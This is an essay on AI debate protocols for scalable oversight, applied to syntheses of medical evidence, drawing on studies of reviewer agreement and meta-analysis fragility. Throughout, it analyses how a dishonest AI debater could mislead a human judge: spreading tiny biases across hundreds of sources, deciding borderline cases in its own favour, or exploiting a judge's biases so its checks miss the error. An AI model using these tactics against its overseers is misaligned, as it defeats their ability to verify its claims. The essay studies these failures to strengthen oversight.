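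ρ also depends on how the evidence is combined. In the earlier example of a hundred trials, 60 were favourable. If Alice claims only that most were favourable, ten of the 60 would have to be wrong for the claim to fail, so ρ = 6. If she claims that the combined weight of evidence favours the drug, five wrong trials are enough, because each unfavourable trial counted for more than a favourable one, so ρ = 12.

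A claim that depends on all $q$ of its subclaims is far more delicate. One false subclaim overturns it, and Bob can hide the false one anywhere, so each subclaim needs only a $1/q$ chance of being wrong. This gives ρ = $q$. No claim with $q$ subclaims can have a higher ρ, since the chance that at least one subclaim is wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. A chain of 30 necessary steps therefore has ρ = 30, while a vote of 30 studies with 20 in favour has ρ = 4.

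Stability also protects Alice from a judge's errors. In the supplement debate, she wins 1/32 when the judge accepts a true claim and loses 31/32 when the judge rejects one. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, she loses about 0.02 on average. In the vote with two thirds in favour, if Bob denies the majority, he must doubt at least one favourable study by 25% or more. Alice picks that study and gains at least 0.2 on average when the judge reads it, even with the same 5% error rate.

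### Correcting the definition

The main theorem in the paper's 2025 version was wrong because of how that version measured small errors. It limited the change in each subclaim's conditional probability, meaning its probability given the answers to other subclaims. The July 2026 version instead limits the change in each subclaim's overall, or marginal, probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, three of the revised paper's six authors, found and fixed the error.

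The two definitions give different results when Bob's doubts are linked. Suppose ten subclaims must all be true, and Bob says that exactly one is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. He gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false, but if the first nine are true, he gives the tenth a 100% chance of being false. Under the old definition, that 100% is an enormous error, so an argument could count as stable without surviving Bob's doubts. Under the new one, his doubts amount to a 10% error in each subclaim, and a stable argument must survive them.

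This matters for evidence synthesis because studies can be wrong for the same reason. Suppose two thirds of a large literature is favourable, and each favourable study has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the majority is almost certain to survive. But suppose instead there is a 40% chance that a common fault makes a random quarter of the favourable studies wrong. Each still has a 10% chance of being wrong, but the majority now has a 40% chance of being overturned.

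*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) illustrates the old definition of a stable argument with one where 90% confidence in each subclaim leads to perhaps 95% confidence in the main claim. The corrected definition allows doubt to grow from one level to the next instead of requiring it to shrink. In the drug example, 10% doubt about each study may mean 40% doubt about the conclusion.

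The corrected definition has an advantage, though, because it gives the vote ρ = 4 however the studies' errors are related. Brown-Cohen and Irving had shown that enough independent evidence makes a stable argument possible, and then asked how anyone would know that the evidence was independent. A judge who sees three pieces of evidence for a claim may not be able to tell whether one could be wrong without the others.

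### Fitting two hundred studies into the tree

The paper doesn't apply its theorem to a literature of realistic size. Doing so raises several difficulties, which follow from the theorem and the definition of stability.

The computation needed by the Bob in the proof grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims. Their answers can be combined in $2^q$ ways. The number of nudges grows with $2^q$, each nudge changes $2^q$ probabilities, and writing out the whole list adds another factor of $2^q$. With three subclaims, $2^{3q}$ is 512. With ten, it is about a billion, and with 200 it has 181 digits. The paper therefore assumes that $q$ is a small constant. Its drug example treats the whole literature as a single vote, but the proof does not provide a Bob that could feasibly handle a vote of 200 studies.

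Alice could try splitting the vote into smaller pieces. If 134 of the 200 studies are favourable, she might claim 67 in each half, then split each half again, as in the debate about 1,024 studies. But both counts must be right at every split, so ρ = 2 each time. Reaching a single study takes eight rounds, and an honest Alice is guaranteed only $1/2^9$, or 1/512. A single misclassified study makes the exact count false, even though the original claim would still have been true with 33 errors.

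Claiming minimum counts doesn't restore the stability. Suppose Alice says that at least 101 studies are favourable, with at least 51 in the first half and at least 50 in the second. Both parts of every split must still be true, so her case depends on 101 particular studies all being favourable, and Bob can spread his doubt over them.

Alice could also divide the studies into small groups, take a majority in each group and then take a majority of the groups, but this can give the wrong answer. Suppose five of nine studies are favourable, and the three groups of three contain 3, 1 and 1 of them. Two of the three groups then have unfavourable majorities, even though most of the studies are favourable. The reverse can also happen. If only four studies are favourable and they are split 2, 2 and 0, two of the three groups have favourable majorities. If a dishonest Alice chose the groups, she could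 gerrymander them.

Putting the studies into groups at random would prevent this, and with a clear overall majority the groups would usually give the right answer. But if two thirds of a large literature is favourable, about three in ten random groups of nine would still split five to four one way or the other. One error can reverse the result of such a group, so ρ = 5 there even though ρ = 4 for the literature as a whole. Honest Alice's guarantee requires a limit on ρ that holds at every node the debate might reach. With three levels of groups, raising that limit from 4 to 5 lowers the guarantee from 1/256 to 1/625.

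When payoffs are small, the protocol takes a lot of computation, because Bob's error term η has to be even smaller. Suppose developers want Alice to be right at least 95% of the time, with ρ = 4, three levels and groups of ten, which is enough for a thousand sources. The paper's result about training then requires η to be about 1/25,600. The number of steps Bob needs grows with $q\,2^{3q}/\eta^2$, which is roughly $7\times10^{18}$ before allowing for the length of the claims. The result also requires Alice to have a stable argument that she can defend on all but about one question in 25,600.

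These figures come from upper bounds, so a cleverer Bob might need far less. In a simple vote he probably would, because he can treat all the favourable studies alike. Brown-Cohen and Irving think that following the protocol exactly may be too restrictive for practical training. They suggest that experimenters keep its main features, such as letting the prover choose where to look and rewarding the prover for predicting the estimator's inconsistencies.

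### Sampling instead of estimating

Li and colleagues avoid the exponential amount of work by replacing Bob's probabilities with random sampling. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. From her answers and the rule for combining them, Bob calculates ρ, which measures how sensitive her argument is to small errors. If ρ is above an agreed limit, he shows that her argument is too sensitive and she loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, weighted towards those that matter more, and the debate continues on that subclaim. At the final subclaim, the judge checks whether Alice's answer is right.

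Bob doesn't need to know which subclaim is false. If Alice's claim is false, he has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of picking a false answer at each level, and so at least a $1/\rho^d$ chance of doing so at all $d$ levels. In the drug example, if there is no majority, at least a quarter of the studies Alice lists as favourable must not be favourable, so checking one at random has at least a 25% chance of exposing her.

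This suits large literatures much better. A vote of 200 studies can be a single node, with no need for groups or exact counts. If 134 are favourable, ρ is just under 4, and a judge who checks 11 randomly chosen studies has about a 95% chance of catching a false claim. At two hours a study, that takes 22 hours instead of 400 for all 200. If only 51% of a large literature is favourable, the judge must check 152 studies for the same chance.

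The guarantees are also stronger than in prover-estimator debate, where Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, so developers have to keep retraining him as she changes. Here, each debater's honest strategy works against any opponent and on every individual question, whereas the earlier soundness guarantee holds only on average over many questions. A judge willing to repeat the protocol could therefore use it to settle a particular dispute.

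If Alice loses after a single failed check, honest mistakes would often make her lose even when her conclusion is true. Suppose the judge disagrees with 5% of an honest Alice's appraisals. A sample of 11 studies then has about a 43% chance of including at least one disagreement. The judge would do better to look at the share of checks she fails, because an honest Alice fails about 5%, while one who invents a two-thirds majority fails at least 25%.

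For a simple vote, however, Bob contributes very little, because a computer could calculate ρ and pick the studies. Chen and colleagues use much the same idea in their protocols without an opponent. Li and colleagues point out that their condition is more general because it lets Bob sample some subclaims more often than others. Chen and colleagues also think it natural to require that conclusions survive a few wrong human answers, because human judgement is prone to error. If a conclusion isn't robust enough, they suggest rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. A majority answer would reduce random disagreement about an appraisal, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that most people make.

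Bob has more to do when the tree is deeper, but the judge needs more checks with each added level. Suppose each favourable study must pass five separate checks, for instance on its randomisation and its missing data. The vote has ρ = 4 and each study has ρ = 5, so one debate has a 1 in 20 chance of exposing a false conclusion. The judge needs 59 individual checks for a 95% chance of exposing it. Reading 11 whole studies and making all five checks on each would reach the same target with 55 checks.

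No protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better. Li and colleagues' limit for arguments whose leaves must all be true is a special case of a broader result. If every node in a tree with d levels has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the leaves are different, any method that is right at least 95% of the time needs at least $0.9\,\rho^d$ human judgements, again counting Bob's. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 58. To get past this limit, Li and colleagues suggest finding a way to exploit Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

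### Does this answer the worry about obfuscation?

Barnes replied to Brown-Cohen and Irving on the AI Alignment Forum. Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts. The paper's title, Barnes wrote, was "a bit misleading". Irving agreed with the comment. (The 2026 version keeps the title, although its abstract says only that the protocol mitigates the problem.)

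Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on safety arguments based on debate, asked why the result shouldn't change people's minds. Pfau suggested that Barnes might have already known that obfuscation threatened only completeness, or might think Bob's refutations would be too inefficient to matter in practice. Barnes replied that obfuscation had always been a problem of completeness, since anyone can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano had wanted a way to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same, and Barnes didn't think the protocol solved the examples in their original post.

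The disagreement is therefore about which arguments people need to be able to trust. If most important conclusions have a stable argument, rejecting the unstable ones does little harm. Barnes thought exceptions were easy to find but was unsure how common they are. The debaters in the OpenAI physics experiments might have used the wrong tactics, and might have found more stable arguments by relying on several independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge that their result doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments.

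When another reader, Thomas Kwa, asked for an example of a claim without a stable argument, Barnes said that an argument must be compact as well as stable, and that making it more stable tends to make it larger. Success depends on how quickly the judge gains evidence about who is lying while exploring the tree. Barnes also read the stability condition as ruling out any argument whose errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. That was a fair reading of the old definition, but the corrected one allows such arguments. However, a claim that needs two subclaims has ρ = 2, and each further level halves Alice's guaranteed payoff.

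Irving added that Alice must also know the answers to her subclaims. Otherwise, she could rewrite almost any question in a mathematical form that spreads the evidence over a huge number of subclaims, which would make the argument stable even though she couldn't answer them. This requirement rules out making a synthesis stable by citing many considerations that Alice can't assess, since turning the supplement's 32 judgements into a thousand would not make them easier to trust.

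Pfau suggested measuring how often stable arguments exist. In one proposed test, the debaters can see a textbook's proof of a theorem but the judge can't, and the debaters argue about whether the proof uses some other theorem. A dishonest debater can offer a correct proof different from the book's, so the honest debater has to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau found it unclear what would count as independent evidence in that test. Evidence syntheses should be easier, because separate studies are at least candidates for independent evidence, but an expert's sense of which studies to trust may be just as hard to break into parts.

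Barnes still hoped for a protocol that could accept some large, unstable arguments by identifying when the debaters would know which part of the tree contained any flaw. In a synthesis, such a protocol would accept a close vote if Bob had read every study and could point to any that Alice had misreported. Prover-estimator debate doesn't take Bob's knowledge into account. A conclusion supported by 50 of 99 studies has ρ = 50 whether the 50 claims are about patient numbers that anyone can look up or flaws that nobody can measure.

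Another commenter asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the protocol assumes two debaters with similar abilities, which is reasonable if both are copies of one model. If Alice is much stronger, she may be able to make arguments that Bob can't resist.

Another reader, Charlie Steiner, raised the possibility that the judge is systematically biased. Suppose people always rate pleasant-sounding claims as probable and unpleasant ones as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses which to pursue, so she can lead the debate to wherever people's judgements are inconsistent. Bob then loses whether he tells the truth or predicts the judge. Irving called this a big issue and said that following every branch of the argument wouldn't fix it.

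## Errors too small to see in any one source

Suppose Alice reviews 200 independent sources on whether a drug works, and none of them is evidence either way. Each should get a likelihood ratio of 1.00, but she gives every one of them 1.02. Her ratios multiply to

$$1.02^{200}\approx 52,$$

which takes a judge from even odds to 98% confidence that the drug works.

A favourable trial has a ratio of 1.02 if, for instance, trials of its kind come out favourable 51% of the time when the drug works and 50% of the time when it doesn't. Nobody can see a difference that small by reading a trial report. The 200 studies that shared a questionnaire also had ratios of about 1.02, but each of those was correct on its own, and they misled the judge only when Alice multiplied them. Here she is right to multiply, but every weight is slightly wrong.

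### Where halving leads

Suppose Bob has weighed all 200 sources himself and knows the total ratio should be 1, not the 52 Alice claims. He can start halving the set of sources as usual. Alice claims a ratio of 7.2 for each hundred sources, then 2.7 for each fifty and 1.6 for each twenty-five. After eight rounds at most, they disagree about whether one source has a ratio of 1.02 or 1.00. The judge can read that source, but can't see an error that small. The judge could easily tell 52 from 1, but would have to read all 200 sources to know which was right.

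This didn't happen in the debate about 1,024 studies because each study was either favourable or not, whereas a weight can be wrong by any amount. However thinly Alice spread her lie, she had to plainly misclassify at least one study.

Irving and colleagues mention a similar example, the mean of a large dataset, which the judge would also check by halving. They note that even this simple statistic takes many rounds of debate, and that the judge has to understand how the debaters specify the subsets. A small bias adds another difficulty. If Alice's mean is too high by 0.02, at least one half of the data must have a mean that is too high by 0.02 or more. But if she has raised every item equally, the mean of every subset is too high by exactly 0.02, so splitting the data never makes the error easier to see.

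The judge could refuse to count any weight too small to check, such as a ratio between 0.9 and 1.1. That would stop Alice, but it would also throw out 200 sources that really had ratios of 1.02 and together justified 98% confidence. A dishonest Bob could also get those sources thrown out by insisting that each was worthless. The judge would see the same thing at the leaf in both debates.

### Plausible steps and an implausible total

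Financial auditors face a similar problem. A company can misstate a hundred small items, none large enough to matter alone, and report a badly misleading profit. Auditors therefore have to consider small misstatements together as well as individually. A single-path check has no step where the judge considers small errors together.

Irving and colleagues noticed the problem in the simulation of a random process. If each step includes some noise, a dishonest Alice can choose the noise so that every step looks plausible but the final result is one that an honest simulation would almost never produce.

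Reviewers make many decisions that could reasonably go either way. Suppose 40 of the 200 studies are borderline: half of all trained readers would include each one and half would exclude it. If Alice decides all 40 in the drug's favour, Bob can't win by challenging any of them, since half of all readers would agree with her. But if a randomly chosen reader decided each case, the chance that all 40 decisions would favour the drug is about one in a trillion.

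Irving and colleagues consider several remedies. One is for the question to specify the random numbers in advance, which makes the simulation deterministic, but they doubt that real systems could learn to play the resulting game. Another is for Bob to look for a quantity that behaves implausibly because the random variations don't cancel out as they should, which he could sometimes find. In the example, he would point out that all 40 borderline decisions favour the drug. Irving and colleagues don't think such a quantity always exists, and in this example the argument works only if the judge accepts that the 40 decisions were borderline.

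Bob could also produce a second review that is just as plausible at each step but reaches the opposite conclusion. This would be good evidence that the method can't settle the question. But a dishonest Bob might be able to do this against a reasonable review too. Irving and colleagues left open how to design a natural protocol for random processes.

### One reading or many

A judge can look for a small bias by taking a random sample of sources, estimating the weight of each and comparing the average with Alice's. The number of sources the judge must read depends on how much the judge's estimates vary. Suppose a single estimate of the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio is typically off by 0.3, or a factor of about 1.35 in the ratio itself. If the judge reads one source and sides with whichever debater's number is closer, the honest debater wins 51% of the time. A model might learn something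 from that edge over thousands of training debates, but it is almost no help in settling a single dispute.

If single judgements have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and Alice's average bias is $\delta$, the number of judgements needed is

$$n=\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% (counting biases in either direction), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real bias. With $\sigma=0.3$, detecting a bias of 0.1 takes about 71 judgements, and detecting a bias of 0.02 (roughly the logarithm of 1.02) takes about 1,760.

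There are only 200 sources, so nearly nine people would have to read each one. If a single judge read all 200 once and added up their own estimates, their random errors would typically throw the total off by about 4.2, which is more than Alice's entire bias of 4.

This kind of bias is harder to detect in a large literature. Alice could reach the same false total from 1,000 sources with a bias of 0.004 in each, and detecting that would take about 44,000 judgements, or 44 for every source. By contrast, a judge can expose an invented two-thirds majority by sampling the same small number of studies whether the literature contains 200 or 20,000. The figures depend heavily on how much the estimates are assumed to vary. If they varied by 0.1 instead of 0.3, about 196 judgements would be enough to detect the original bias.

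Bob is most useful when Alice has concentrated her error in a few sources. Suppose the total is always 4 too high, but the number of sources she spreads that error over varies, and Bob can lead the judge to the affected ones.

| Sources that contain the error | Error in each ratio | Judgements needed with Bob's help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a factor of 55 | 1 |
| 10 | a factor of 1.49 | 5 |
| 50 | a factor of 1.08 | 111 |
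| 100 | a factor of 1.04 | 441 |
| 200 | a factor of 1.02 | 1,764 |

In the top row, a judge who picked sources at random would read about a hundred before finding the bad one, so Bob saves the judge a lot of work by pointing to it. In the bottom row, all the sources are equally bad, so Bob's choice is no better than a random one. He can still tell the judge that Alice's weights lean towards the drug and that a sample would be worth taking, but he can't make the sample any smaller.

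Sampling also measures only the difference between Alice and the judge. If the judge has the same bias of 0.02, their averages will match no matter how many sources the judge reads.

### When the judge's answers vary

The simplest version of doubly-efficient debate assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed one for people whose answers vary, and it solves part of this problem. At each step that needs human judgement:

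1. Alice states the probability that a person would say yes.
2. She and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and subtract 1 if the sum is 1 or more. If the result is no greater than Alice's probability, she records a yes, and otherwise a no.
3. Bob can stop the debate here if he thinks her probability is wrong. The judge then puts this one question to people many times and rules against Alice if the share who say yes is too far from her figure.

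If Bob never stops Alice, her last entry decides the debate. In the caffeine review, Alice might say that a person has a three-quarters chance of seeing a clear flaw in some study. If Bob objects, she wins as long as close to three quarters of the people asked see one.

The second step is a joint coin flip. The result is random as long as one debater's number is random, so neither debater can control it. This stops Alice from deciding all 40 borderline studies in her own favour. She has to give each a probability of 50%, so about half will go against her.

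Alice can still misstate each probability slightly. Suppose the drug wins if at least 101 of the 200 studies get a yes, and people are evenly split on every study. If Alice honestly reports 50% each time, the drug wins about 47% of the time, but if she reports 55%, it wins about 91% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that in a procedure of $T$ steps, errors of around $1/T$ in the probabilities can add up to a large change in the result.

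The protocol therefore also requires that if no human answer's probability changes by more than $\Delta$, the probability that the procedure ends in a yes changes by less than $K\Delta$, for some number $K$. When $K$ is small, small errors in every answer at once have little effect on the probability of a yes. The number of questions the judge must ask people grows with $K^2$, so the protocol saves work only if $K$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$.

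For a sum of 200 yes-or-no answers, $K$ depends on how close the result is. One more yes changes a majority vote only if exactly 100 of the other 199 answers are yes. When people are evenly split on every study, that happens about 5.6% of the time, so $K$ is about 200 × 5.6%, or 11. The table shows how precise Alice's probabilities must be so that shading all of them moves the result by at most ten percentage points. The last column gives the number of people the judge would have to ask to measure one probability that precisely, using the usual formula for opinion polls.

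| How the 200 answers combine | $K$ | Error allowed in each probability | People to ask about one study |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 must be yes | 200 | 0.05 points | 3.8 million |
| Majority, with people evenly split on each study | 11 | 0.9 points | 12,000 |
| Majority, with two thirds of people saying yes to each study | 4.3 | 2.3 points | 1,800 |

The judge could instead ask one person about each study and count the answers, which would take 200 questions. For a sum of this size, checking a single step therefore takes more human work than carrying out the whole procedure. A longer list of sources doesn't help if the vote is close, because $K$ is then about $0.8\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ studies, so $K^2$ grows in proportion to $n$.

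A clear majority does help. If two thirds of people say yes, $K$ never rises much above 6, so the number of people to ask levels off at about 3,500. The protocol starts to save work once the literature is larger than that. The condition is also stricter than necessary when the majority is clear. If people became ten percentage points less likely to say yes to every study, the vote would still come out the same way about 97% of the time.

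Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figures are much larger than those in the table, because they chose constants to make the proof work rather than to save effort. Even with $K=1$, the judge in their protocol asks the challenged question about 20 million times. Better constants could greatly reduce this number, but detecting an error half as large will always take about four times as many answers.

As in the simpler version, an honest Alice must also predict people's mistakes, including any tendency to judge every study slightly too generously. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to a judge who answers some questions wrongly.

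### How much reviewers differ

Studies of reviewers show how much their appraisals vary and whether those appraisals are biased in one direction. The studies don't measure likelihood ratios, so the figure of 0.3 is still an assumption.

Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, compared three risk-of-bias ratings for each of 50 trials from 50 published meta-analyses. One rating came from the meta-analysis itself, one from the team's own panel of three reviewers, who hadn't seen that rating, and one from ChatGPT-o3, a 2025 model. All three used the RoB 2 tool, whose possible ratings are low risk, some concerns and high risk.

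The team measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. For the overall rating, kappa was 0.56 within the panel, 0.36 between the panel and the original authors, and 0.14 between the authors and the model. Gandhi and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which kappa was only 0.04 among experienced reviewers judging bias from departures from the intended treatment. If a debate ended at that question, its outcome would depend almost entirely on who judged it.

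The direction of the disagreements matters more than their number for accumulated error. The panel and the authors gave the same overall rating to 27 of the 50 trials. Of the other 23, the panel was stricter on 19 and the authors on four. With the categories scored 0, 1 and 2, the authors' ratings averaged 0.36 lower than the panel's. If a difference of one category shifted the log likelihood ratio by 0.1 (an invented figure), that gap would shift it by 0.036 for each favourable trial, nearly twice the bias in the opening example. Over 200 favourable trials, it would multiply the odds by more than 1,000.

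A gap of 0.36 is fairly easy to detect. The differences between the two sets of ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.71, so by the formula above, 31 trials would be enough. A gap a tenth as large would take about 3,100. But detecting the gap doesn't show who is right. Gandhi and colleagues suspect that review authors have an incentive to rate trials leniently, because lenient ratings make a review's conclusions look stronger, but they call their own panel a benchmark rather than the truth. A judge who rated like the review authors would accept a lenient Alice's appraisals, while one who rated like the panel would find fault with many of them.

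### Which way the models lean

ChatGPT-o3 was stricter than either group of people, rating 34% of the trials as high risk, compared with 22% for the panel and 12% for the authors. Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, tested four models from early 2025 on 100 trials rated with RoB 2. All four also gave more ratings of "some concerns" or "high risk" than the human reviewers had. Their kappas against published human ratings were between 0.06 and 0.13, not far below the 0.15 to 0.20 that Nyrhi and colleagues describe as typical of trained reviewers. When a model rated the same trials twice, its kappa with itself was only 0.34 to 0.52.

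In other tasks the bias goes the other way. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a review of automation research, describes two studies in which models scored the quality of clinical guidelines higher than people did. In *Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies*, which covers 1,423 articles, three models scored the validity evidence higher than people did and the sampling lower. So a judge can't apply one correction for "AI strictness" to a whole synthesis, because the bias can be consistent on each question but differ between questions.

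A model can still disagree with reference ratings of a study's risk of bias when it is given the relevant passages. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, GPT-5-mini received the passages that people had identified as relevant in 128 observational studies. Its ratings matched the reference ratings 64.5% of the time, compared with 87.5% to 91.4% for human reviewers. This suggests that at least some of the disagreement comes from judgement and would remain even if a debate led everyone to the right passage.

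### Whole bodies of evidence

Reviewers also rate how certain a whole body of evidence is, usually with a system called GRADE. They often agree more on these ratings. In *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, one reviewer's agreement with three colleagues ranged from a kappa of 0.5 to 1.0. Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) tested GRADE on network meta-analyses, which compare several treatments at once, and found moderate to substantial agreement between assessors.

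Asking the judge about the whole synthesis instead of one leaf might help, but GRADE ratings are coarse and slow to produce. GRADE has only four levels of certainty, so two reviewers can agree on the level while disagreeing about much of the reasoning behind it. In one study, the median time to rate a network ranged from 160 to 481 minutes. The same study compared GRADE with a rival method, CINeMA, and found that agreement between them fell from 1 for the simplest network to 0.42 for the most complex.

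### Putting the bias in one place

Reviewers can reduce their disagreement by agreeing on instructions first. *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials*, by Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues, describes a team that spent about 40 hours practising with RoB 2 and writing instructions for its own review. After that, agreement was 0.11 on the first five studies and 0.42 on the remaining 11. The average time per study fell from 168.5 minutes to 41.

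Instructions that make reviewers agree more help a judge look for small biases, because the judge needs fewer estimates when they vary less. But instructions can also create a bias. If they tell everyone to assume that a trial was sound wherever the report leaves out details, the reviewers will agree more often and will all be too lenient, so better agreement alone doesn't show that the ratings are right.

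Bob can, however, challenge a written instruction. Gandhi and colleagues think that one line in their prompt may explain much of ChatGPT-o3's strictness. It told the model to rely only on what the article reported, which probably discouraged it from looking up trial registrations that could have resolved unclear points. If Alice used that prompt, Bob could show the judge the instruction and argue that it biases all 200 ratings in the same direction, without having to prove a tiny error in each one. If her bias came from a habit that nobody had written down, he would again have to ask for 1,760 readings.

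## How much real syntheses depend on single errors

Suppose Bob finds a mistake in Alice's review. If correcting it would reverse her conclusion, the judge can settle the debate by checking that one mistake, but a conclusion that depends on a single error may well fail the stability condition of prover-estimator debate. If her conclusion would survive the correction, it is more stable, but the judge learns very little from the mistake about whether the conclusion is true. The value of checking a single path therefore depends on how often one correction changes the result of a real review.

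A conclusion can occasionally be stable and still depend on a single point. Suppose reviewers take a weighted vote in which one huge trial has more than half the weight. The result always matches that trial's, so a 1% chance that the trial is wrong means a 1% chance that the conclusion is wrong, which gives ρ = 1. It is also obvious which trial to check. An argument with 30 necessary steps can also fail at a single point, but it has ρ = 30 because the error could be in any of the 30 steps.

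Researchers have used two methods to measure how much syntheses depend on single errors. Some look for the smallest change that would reverse a published result, placing it where it would have the most effect. Others correct mistakes that reviewers actually made and recalculate the result. Syntheses look much more fragile by the first method than by the second.

### The smallest change that could matter

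The fragility index of a meta-analysis is the smallest number of patients whose outcomes would have to change for the pooled result to gain or lose statistical significance. Researchers usually call a result significant if its P-value is below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that extreme less than 5% of the time. In *Fragility Index of Meta-analyses*, Atal, Porcher and colleagues (2019) calculated the index for 906 meta-analyses of yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient died. All came from systematic reviews of health care published by Cochrane. Among the 400 significant results, the median index was 12, and 29% had an index of five or less.

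A larger study of Cochrane reviews found even more fragility. Xing, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the properties of the fragility index of meta-analyses*, examined 1,040 significant results and found a median fragility index of 5. In 22% of them, changing one patient's outcome was enough to remove the significance. But the main analysis used a correction that usually widens the margin of error when there are few studies. The share fell to 11% without the correction, and to 7% with a model that assumes the same true effect in every study.

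Results that narrowly miss significance are fragile too. In *Reverse fragility index shows high fragility in Cochrane meta-analyses*, Sharifan, Harrod and colleagues (2026) examined 280 results with P-values between 0.05 and 0.20. The median result would have become significant if three outcomes had been different.

The index describes a worst case. A computer searches the trials for the patients whose outcomes would move the result fastest, and a real mistake would have to affect exactly those patients to do as much damage. A result can also lose significance when the evidence has barely changed. Suppose a correction moves a pooled result from 1.96 to 1.95 standard errors from zero, just below the usual threshold. The result is no longer significant, but the likelihood ratio for the best-fitting effect over no effect only falls from 6.8 to 6.7. Bob's correction would refute Alice if she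 had claimed that the result was significant, but it would barely weaken a claim that the drug probably works.

Other researchers ask whether a result depends on a single study. Shenhav (2015), in *Quantifying replicability in systematic reviews*, proposed the r-value, which tests whether an effect appears in at least two studies. If the r-value is above 0.05, the meta-analysis may be significant only because of one study. Panagiotou, Voorhies and colleagues, in *Meta-analysis as a simultaneous inference problem*, applied this test to 9,863 significant Cochrane meta-analyses, each with at least five studies. In 30% of them, the significance depended on one study. The share was lower in breast cancer reviews, where *Quantifying replicability and consistency in systematic reviews* (2019) ruled out dependence on one study for 57 of 70 significant results.

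### Dropping a little data

Economists have found the same fragility within individual studies. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, 2020) looked for the small part of a dataset that most affects its conclusion. In a trial of small loans in Mexico, removing one of 16,500 observations changed whether the loans appeared to raise or lower household profits. In a study of Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme, dropping less than 1% of the data reversed the estimated effect on some health outcomes. They also tested two analyses that combined seven trials of small loans, and both were sensitive to some degree to removing a little of the data.

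Finding the most influential data by brute force is usually impossible. To try every way of dropping four observations out of 400, a computer would have to repeat the analysis more than a billion times. At one second each, this would take over 33 years. Broderick and colleagues instead calculate how quickly the result changes as each observation counts for slightly less. If $\psi_n$ is that rate for observation $n$, dropping a set $S$ of observations changes the result by about

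$$-\sum_{n\in S}\psi_n.$$

To turn a positive result negative, a researcher sorts the observations by $\psi_n$, drops the ones that raise the result most, and reruns the analysis without them. The sum is only an approximation, but the rerun shows for certain whether the result has reversed. In a debate, Bob could do the search and the judge would only need to confirm one calculation.

A large dataset doesn't prevent the problem. In an invented example, 100,000 people have outcomes that follow a bell curve and average 0.02 standard deviations above zero. The average is more than six standard errors from zero, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But dropping the highest 1% of outcomes lowers the average by about 0.027 standard deviations, which makes it negative. Whether dropping so few people can reverse the sign depends on how large the effect is compared with the variation between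 people, and collecting more data doesn't change that.

The highest 1% of outcomes might be accurate. If Bob leads the judge to the decisive Mexican household and its record is correct, he has shown that the estimate is fragile but hasn't found an error. Broderick and colleagues don't recommend throwing out fragile results, only being more careful about applying them to somewhat different populations. Some of the results they examined held up when 5% or even 10% of the data was removed.

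### What happened when people corrected real mistakes

The largest test with real errors concerns retracted trials, which journals or authors have withdrawn, often because of problems with the data. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) identified 1,330 retracted trials, searched for reviews that had pooled their results, and recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses without those trials. The direction of the pooled effect changed in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, its statistical significance in 16.0%, and both in 3.9%.

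Some of these changes weren't reversals, because the team also counted meta-analyses that had no trials left. Every trial had been withdrawn in 205 of the 4,095 meta-analyses it considered. Only 218 meta-analyses changed in both direction and significance, so those 205 could account for most of them.

Most of the meta-analyses contained one retracted trial, and the median share of retracted trials was one in six. Retractions affected smaller meta-analyses more, and the odds of a change in direction were 2.6 times as high for a meta-analysis of ten studies as for one of 20 or more. This matters for a synthesis of a thousand sources because nearly all the evidence about single errors comes from much smaller syntheses. The median significant meta-analysis in Xing and colleagues' data had seven studies.

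Retractions are unusual, but mistakes in copying data are very common. In *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events* (2022), an earlier project with several of the same authors, Xu, Yu and colleagues compared the numbers in 201 reviews of side effects with the original sources. They couldn't reproduce the data for 17% of the 10,386 trials. One review recorded 482 patients with heart failure in a trial that had reported 68, because the reviewers had copied the number who stopped treatment due to toxicity. In 85% of the reviews, at least one meta-analysis contained an error.

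Side effects are often rare, so a small error can change the result substantially. If two patients die in one group and one dies in another group of the same size, misreading the two as a one hides a doubled risk. But most conclusions held when Xu and colleagues corrected 288 of the meta-analyses with extraction errors. The direction of the effect changed in 3.5% and its statistical significance in 6.6%. They left out meta-analyses where an ambiguous definition made it impossible to determine the true number.

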